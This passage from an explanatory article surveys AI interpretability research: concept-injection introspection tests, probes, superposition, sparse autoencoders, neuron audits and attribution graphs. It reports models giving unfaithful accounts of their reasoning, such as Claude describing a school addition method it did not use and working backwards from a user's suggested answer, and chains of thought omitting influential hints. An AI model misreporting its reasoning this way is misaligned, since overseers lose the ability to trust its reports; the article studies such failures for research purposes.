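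In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had said it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the "bread" vector into its activations before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The result also shows how a model's explanation after the fact can be wrong, since the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

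### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time. It named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

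Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". If it had partly recognised the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was, which they liken to what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

In their controls, Qwen was also more willing to say yes than the models Lindsey tested. At one setting, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting real injections at the same layer, so it was still detecting some of them. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its yes answers there are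 poor evidence of detection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the cause inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. One set of internal signals responds to many different disturbances and suppresses a second set, which otherwise makes the model answer no. Before its assistant training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a model from the OLMo family, reliable detection first appeared with preference training, the type of training that also made OLMo-3 less open about hints.

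Assistant training may also hide some of this ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts, so a model's denial is no more reliable than a vivid description of them. When the researchers removed refusal-related activity from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that Lindsey's main experiment can't show whether a model detected a change to its activations or only that something was odd, because both are true in exactly the same trials. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated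 text from altered activations.

Lindsey had found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected over it, which suggests they don't simply mistake the injection for text. This is only a partial answer, because copying a sentence is easier than identifying why one's state is unusual. Outsiders also can't run the new test on Claude's activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B shows signs of detecting a concept injected only earlier in the conversation, but doesn't establish whether that signal would pass the test. Training could probably teach models to pass it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a model that learned to detect injections of unfamiliar concepts with high accuracy and no false alarms. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model trained for the task may have learned a special-purpose detector.

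### What a self-report is evidence of

An admission in a chain of thought is better evidence than an omission. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. If the model mentions influential hints 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and never mentions a hint that had no influence, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of influence only to 43%. At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of 89.9%, the probability would fall to about 9%. Because the strength of this evidence varies so much between models, developers need to measure the rate for each model and preferably for each type of influence.

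The explanations a model gives after a decision seem more reliable about its general tendencies than about that particular decision. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice. The models then reported those weights accurately, even though nothing in the text revealed them. They may have been recalling what training had taught them about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. By contrast, models can misdescribe how they do even a simple task, such as adding two numbers.

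The frozen program is a difficult case for both kinds of account. Reacting to the word "kill" takes very little computation, so the word could influence the model without being mentioned in the chain of thought, as a simple hint can. A chain of thought that never mentioned violence would therefore be weak evidence that the word had no effect. If the chatbot says afterwards that someone might have got hurt, a researcher with access to the activations at least has something specific to look for.

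## Neurons, directions and features

A researcher looking for a representation of harm behind the refusal to "kill" a frozen program first has to choose what to measure, because the numbers that make up the activations are not labelled. Researchers have tried reading single neurons, directions they define in advance, and features that a second network finds. By late 2026 they were arguing again about which of these to trust.

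### Scoring an activation with a probe

A probe measures how far an activation points in one chosen direction. Suppose a layer computes only three numbers instead of several thousand. The researcher gives the model a batch of violent requests and a batch of harmless ones, then averages the activations for each batch (the figures are invented):

violent average = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4)

harmless average = (0.1, 0.2, 0.0)

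Subtracting the harmless average from the violent one gives the direction d = (0.8, 0, 0.4). To score a new activation h, the researcher takes the dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

score = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃

If the question about the frozen program produces the activation (0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its score is 0.48 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.60. The violent average scores 0.88 and the harmless average 0.08, so a reasonable cut-off is halfway between them, at 0.48. The question scores above the cut-off, so it is on the violent side. The largest number in its activation, 0.7, adds nothing to the score because the two batches didn't differ in that position.

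Researchers often let an algorithm pick the direction that best separates the batches, but they compute the score the same way. The choice of examples can matter more than the algorithm. If "kill" appeared in every violent request and in none of the harmless ones, the probe may detect only the word. A model may also have several directions for what people consider one concept. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. A probe built from one kind of text could miss the others.

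A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses that information, as they did with Othello-GPT's board.

Developers also can't rely on a probe to train a concept out of a model. If the concept helps the model do its tasks, penalizing the model for activating the probe may only move the concept to another direction, so the probe's score falls even though the model still uses the concept.

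A probe detects only what someone thought to look for, so a researcher trying to explain a puzzling refusal would like a list of everything the activations represent. Making that list requires some basic unit to use as its entries.

### The cat and car neuron

A single neuron, the obvious unit to study, can respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image model that Google built in 2014, they found one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Dreyer and colleagues later found two in another image model, ResNet50, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. A researcher can't tell from such a neuron's output alone which of these things the network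 has detected.

The superposition hypothesis became the leading explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent five features if the features' directions point from the centre to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot product with its neighbour's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of 0.

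Errors of that size do little harm if later neurons ignore small values and few features are active at once. But if the first and third features are both active, the inactive second feature, which lies between them, reads 0.62, while the two active ones read only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. It also works much better with thousands of dimensions, which have room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

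Under the superposition hypothesis, each neuron contributes to many features, so it looks polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and cites work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

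*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes from a single model of how concepts occur in the world that single-meaning neurons are optimal when there are enough neurons, and that concepts spread across neurons when there are too few. This result is hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody knows how many concepts a chatbot needs.

Compression on this scale is at least possible. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one with 8,192, which it did with a normalised error of 0.078, where 0 is a perfect copy.

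### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of candidate directions from the activations themselves. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

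x̂ = W_d z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's, b and c are learned. The list z is usually longer than x. For example, the encoder in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

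loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and the constant λ sets its size.

For example, let b be zero and suppose the SAE has three directions: "cat" (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "bread" (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly with 0.6 of "cat" and 0.8 of "car", or with 1 of "bread". If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 for the first option and 0.10 for the second, so training favours "bread".

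The penalty rests on the assumption that the explanation with less total activation is closer to how the network works. The loss doesn't measure whether the network uses the "bread" feature for anything. A person or another model, not the SAE, names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and suggesting what they have in common.

### Early success and later disappointment

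In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers applied the method to a small model with one layer of 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

The following year, Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people were using for real work. Lee (2024) explained in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that the features covered subjects from immunology to coding errors, and that some were associated with deception or making bombs. When Anthropic boosted the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge whatever the question, so at least that feature affected its answers.

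Many features turned out to be less precise than their names. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

Features also failed to activate on some examples of their own concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported this fault in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), along with "feature absorption". A feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature already covers that word, and using one feature instead of two reduces the penalty. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the initial S.

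Another problem is that training the same kind of SAE twice from different random starting points produces mostly different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). Shabalin and Piotrowski, who did their research at Anthropic and on its fellowship programme, found something similar with transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Only some 22,000 of the roughly one million features in their largest transcoder had a close match in a second training run. If the features were the network's own units, far more of them should have appeared in both runs.

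The DeepMind team also tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used kinds of jailbreaks missing from the training examples. The researchers expected SAEs to help because a detector built from a few clear features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the examples. Ordinary linear probes did better, with nearly perfect results, and needed little compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would give basic SAE research a lower priority, and later that year the team set out the pragmatic approach it now follows.

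Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, after comparing SAEs with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks under difficult conditions. SAEs sometimes performed better on a particular dataset, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warned that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

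These comparisons are a little unfair to SAEs because they test the task probes are designed for. The DeepMind team had examples of harmful requests to train on. Someone investigating an unexplained refusal has no examples labelled with its cause, but can still use an SAE to find possible causes to test. They will need other evidence before using an incomplete and unstable feature as an explanation.

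In August 2025, Christopher Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that it was "an awkward time" for the field. Successes were increasing quickly, but researchers were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire organised.

### Cammarata looks again

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He argues that most of the evidence for arbitrary mixing was mistaken, including the cat and car neuron, which a paper he co-wrote had made famous.

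Cammarata looked again at the images that activated the neuron, searching for one thing they might all show. He saw a V shape, which fits both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

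According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have a V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than "it is a V-shape neuron". It explains why cats and cars share the neuron, but the neuron's output still doesn't show which of the two is in the picture.

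Cammarata's experiments on the rest of InceptionV1 are more persuasive than the evidence from the single neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now considers 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

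Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share a neuron, the smaller versions should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Instead, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1, provided that other people agree with his judgements of what is interpretable.

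Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", some Bengali text and web addresses encoded in Base64. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes decoding the addresses and finding "pr" words.

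However, a determined person can find a connection between almost any two things, so an explanation written after looking at the examples needs to predict new ones. This is why the pool table and the snail's shell are useful.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figures are for Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

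A neuron in a recent language model usually multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a simple function f:

a = f(g) × u

If g is 3, then f(g) is about 2.9. With u = 2 the output is about 5.7, and with u = −2 it is about −5.7. Strong positive and strong negative outputs can come from quite different inputs, so researchers treat the two signs as separate poles.

Cammarata compares the result with his 2023 project at OpenAI, which found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. He has since looked at GPT-2 XL again.

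| Model and year of study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose short explanation captured more than half the variation in their activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The 2023 test was much stricter than Cammarata's in 2026. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that GPT-4 wrote the 2023 explanations, and only 5,203 of roughly 307,000 captured more than half the variation in a neuron's responses. An explanation could identify the right subject and still fail because it didn't predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. Cammarata asked whether a neuron had one main function, allowing for related functions and weak activations that didn't quite fit.

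Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the results. A neuron that responds to legal language at one pole and recipes at the other has two unrelated meanings, but the neuron would count as two successes because each pole has a single meaning.

The increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different question, not from networks becoming easier to understand, since the first two rows of the table are about the same network. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. The sample of 500 leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the choice of what counts as "one" meaning affects the result much more. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and doesn't want people to put too much weight on a single "cleanliness" score.

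### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay on 10 November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small networks ("experts") and use only some of them for each token.

First, they tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. Each time the model ran, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Loss here measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the loss started at 2.00 (an invented figure), it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

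This means that the model depends mainly on strong activations, which are also the ones researchers can describe best. It doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because different neurons are weak on different inputs. A small average increase could also hide a large one on a rare kind of text, which may be the kind a safety researcher cares about most.

The researchers then grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to which other neurons drove it and what its output affected. This criterion is better than whether the texts look alike to a person, because texts that look unrelated may involve the same computation in the model. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

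Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because a model can use a description that mentions Colorado to distinguish a passage about Denver from a random paragraph, but the description may not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah.

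The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the descriptions give the wrong answer 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Only about 2% of the predicted firings would be real. The actual errors may be less evenly divided, so this example is only a reason not to read 95% accuracy as "95% explained".

In a harder test, the team removed a neuron's activations and replaced the strong ones with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible replacement could reverse. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.08, the simulated values would lower it by about 0.06.

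The agents could also use a neuron's description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because an agent that misunderstood the neuron would be unlikely to write such text.

A month earlier, Shabalin and Piotrowski had found partial support for neurons as units of analysis, because transcoders partly reproduced the neurons they were supposed to replace. In 13 publicly available transcoders, features that nearly copied a single neuron typically accounted for about half of the activity in the later layers. In their own training runs, most of the features that reappeared from a different random start were also near-copies. When they ablated the near-copies involved in addition, one model's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

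Shabalin and Piotrowski also found polysemantic neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its full range of activations was noticeably harder. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons for the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder combined neurons into a clearer "red" feature. Transcoders were also much better than neurons at picking out particular two-word phrases. In a sample of 1,500, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did.

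### What remains in dispute

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz noticed that some OpenAI employees outside the field called the essay historic, while interpretability researchers were calmer.

Goodfire's paper partly answers the objection that "one meaning" is too loose. Tigges and colleagues accept that the number of meanings depends on what people count as one concept, so they test each description by the predictions it supports. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, so they disagree with Nanda less than the essay's title suggests. Other groups still need to try the tests on harder comparisons than random text.

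The results also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a language model. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The neurons all write to that stream, so their directions have to overlap even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect studying neurons to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicted that researchers would need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

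Nanda's other objection would apply even if every description were correct. He told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could, when they fire together, be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is silly, but GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons to check, and a computation can involve far more than two neurons.

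Cammarata thinks the size of the problem may make it easier to solve, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, just as each answer in a crossword limits the words that cross it. The strongest version of this hope is that studying the network's own parts might be most of what interpretability needs, an idea he calls "highly speculative".

In the frozen program example, perfect descriptions of the neurons might show that separate neurons for stopping software, threats and apologies all fired strongly before the model refused. Researchers would still have to find out whether the threat neuron caused the model to apologize and refuse, or whether the model would have refused without that neuron.

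## Tracing a single answer through the network

To find out whether a representation of a threat led to a refusal, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

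### How researchers build the graph

The researchers first replaced the model's neurons with a more readable substitute, the features of a cross-layer transcoder. They kept the attention, which moves information between tokens. An ordinary transcoder feature helps predict the output of one layer, but a cross-layer feature can also contribute to every later layer. This keeps the graph short, because a concept such as "Copenhagen" doesn't need a new feature at each layer. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

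The substitute alone is a rough copy. On a small test model, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time, though the researchers had left out the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, they therefore add error terms that make up the difference between the substitute and the real model, and they fix attention in the pattern that the real model computed for that prompt. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model. It could still produce that output by a different mechanism, just as two different formulas can give the same result for one input.

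With attention fixed, the strength of the link from a source feature s to a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source s is. The weight w(s→t) measures how far the vector that s writes points in the direction that t reads, after attention has moved that vector to t's position. The links into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active only if that total exceeds a threshold.

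In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and a third feature contributes 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2. The total is 3.0, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so "say Austin" is active. Without "Texas", the total would be 1.0 and "say Austin" would be off. Researchers can use the graph in this way to predict what should happen if they remove "Texas" from the real model.

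Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program keeps the features and links with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those that do the same job. In one graph, they combined three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. They do this by hand, and another researcher might group the features differently.

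Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They usually set a group of features to the opposite of its normal activity, then check whether the later features and the output change as predicted. They choose the labels and groups before seeing the results, but they typically try the change at several layers and use the layer where it has the largest effect, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass.

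### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, Claude worked out that Dallas is in Texas, as "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other route was a memorised association, with direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin".

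When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence of the three, because general damage to the model might well stop it from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of California.

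Other groups have since repeated the analysis. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs. In a joint report on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations described a graph of how Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, processed a similar sentence. The graph had the same intermediate "Texas" step and the same kind of shortcut.

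### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

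The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at different positions in the poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In another test, suppressing "rabbit" changed the words in the middle of the line to ones that could lead to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. A second line that had been about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

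The changes to the earlier words justify calling this planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the later numbers from a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, though the model would have nothing to plan. For planning, they require an internal representation that causes both the later word and a context that suits it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also sets a causal test for couplets. It counts a position as an active planning site only if inserting activations there from a poem with another rhyme redirects the model towards that rhyme.

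Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3 models of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", because the word after it should be "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion weights, reliably produced "an" when it was correct. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Boosting the equivalent features in mid-sized models that had produced the wrong article made "an" much more likely, so those models had part of the mechanism.

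The rhyme result carried over less well. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they didn't work backwards from it to shape the line. Even in Claude, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the features that would reveal the planning.

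Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) located rhyme planning in small models but found no suitable features for planning in code or cooking. It suggests that poems are common enough on the web for models to develop distinct features for rhyming sounds. Models may still plan code in ways this method can't detect.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude added 36 and 59 differently from the way schools teach. In the graph, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

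Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the paths were separate. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. Suppressing the 9 should likewise have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers, and their experiment is stronger evidence for the division into two paths than for any detailed account of each digit.

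When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before. Claude had described a correct method for adding the numbers, but it had not used that method. It had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, while its own way of adding had developed because training rewarded correct predictions.

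The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, and Claude had to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

A graph can also expose an unfaithful chain of thought. The researchers asked Claude for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and said that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that Claude got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5, with no sign that it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for that division, Claude became less likely to answer 0.8. The graph did not show why Claude relied on the suggestion.

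### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the error terms, which influence other parts of the graph but which researchers can't explain. Haiku's largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Researchers also measure how much of the influence on an output they can trace through features back to the prompt. This "replacement score" was 0.61 in an example from the small test model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those models are far smaller than Claude, so the higher score doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved.

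The errors can also obscure the part of the computation that researchers most want to explain. When the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capitals, Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was error, so they couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. The request to "kill" a frozen program might be easier to trace because it uses ordinary words. In Claude, "harmful request" features often activate at the line break after the user's message. A graph could show whether "kill" activated these features or promoted a refusal by another route.

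Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. The researchers asked Claude when World War II ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because information had arrived from that option. It didn't show how Claude had recognised 1945 as the right date, because attention had selected the option and the attention pattern was held fixed. A later extension by Kamath and colleagues traces some of the reasons for attention patterns, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that it usually doesn't produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention components.

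A graph normally includes only active features, but an inactive feature can also explain an answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people or questions turn them off. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. The team did this by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

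In tests on the real model, the predictions were also less accurate than the case studies may suggest. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The substitute predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew over the following layers.

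A graph also explains only one answer rather than a general method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite separate evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. The transcoder breaks this structure into a table of special cases. Both descriptions could fit the sum of 36 and 59, but the helix would explain more about how the model adds any two numbers.

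Anthropic estimated that reading the graphs takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. This was still a problem in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. One experiment averaged the activations over a whole message before looking for features. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the message 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking the right message out of ten (74% compared with 95%), because averaging loses specific words.

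*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to models that generate them. *DifFRACT* uses the graph to choose which features to change to correct a model's colour bias. This worked more often than choosing features that were merely active at the same time, but in one of the image models the changes destroyed a third of the objects.

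### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the need for a substitute by training a model that was simpler from the start. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily distribute its computation across the network.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could still perform the task when the activity of everything else was replaced with its average. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, which showed that the model needed those parts.

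In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that did this had 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer produced two signals, one that marked the position of the opening quotation mark and another that was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component then used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text, where it determined the closing mark.

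Another circuit controlled whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicated a list inside a list. A long list dilutes this average. For example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a related method.

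Removing more weights made the circuits clearer, but it also made models of a given size worse at predicting text. Using larger models partly made up for this, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand also took about a day of a researcher's time.

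A use that might take less computing power is explaining models that already exist. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations to and from those of an ordinary model. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training a sparse model and its bridges only on an important kind of decision, such as refusals.

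A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. A single weight can still be part of several circuits and do something different in each.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

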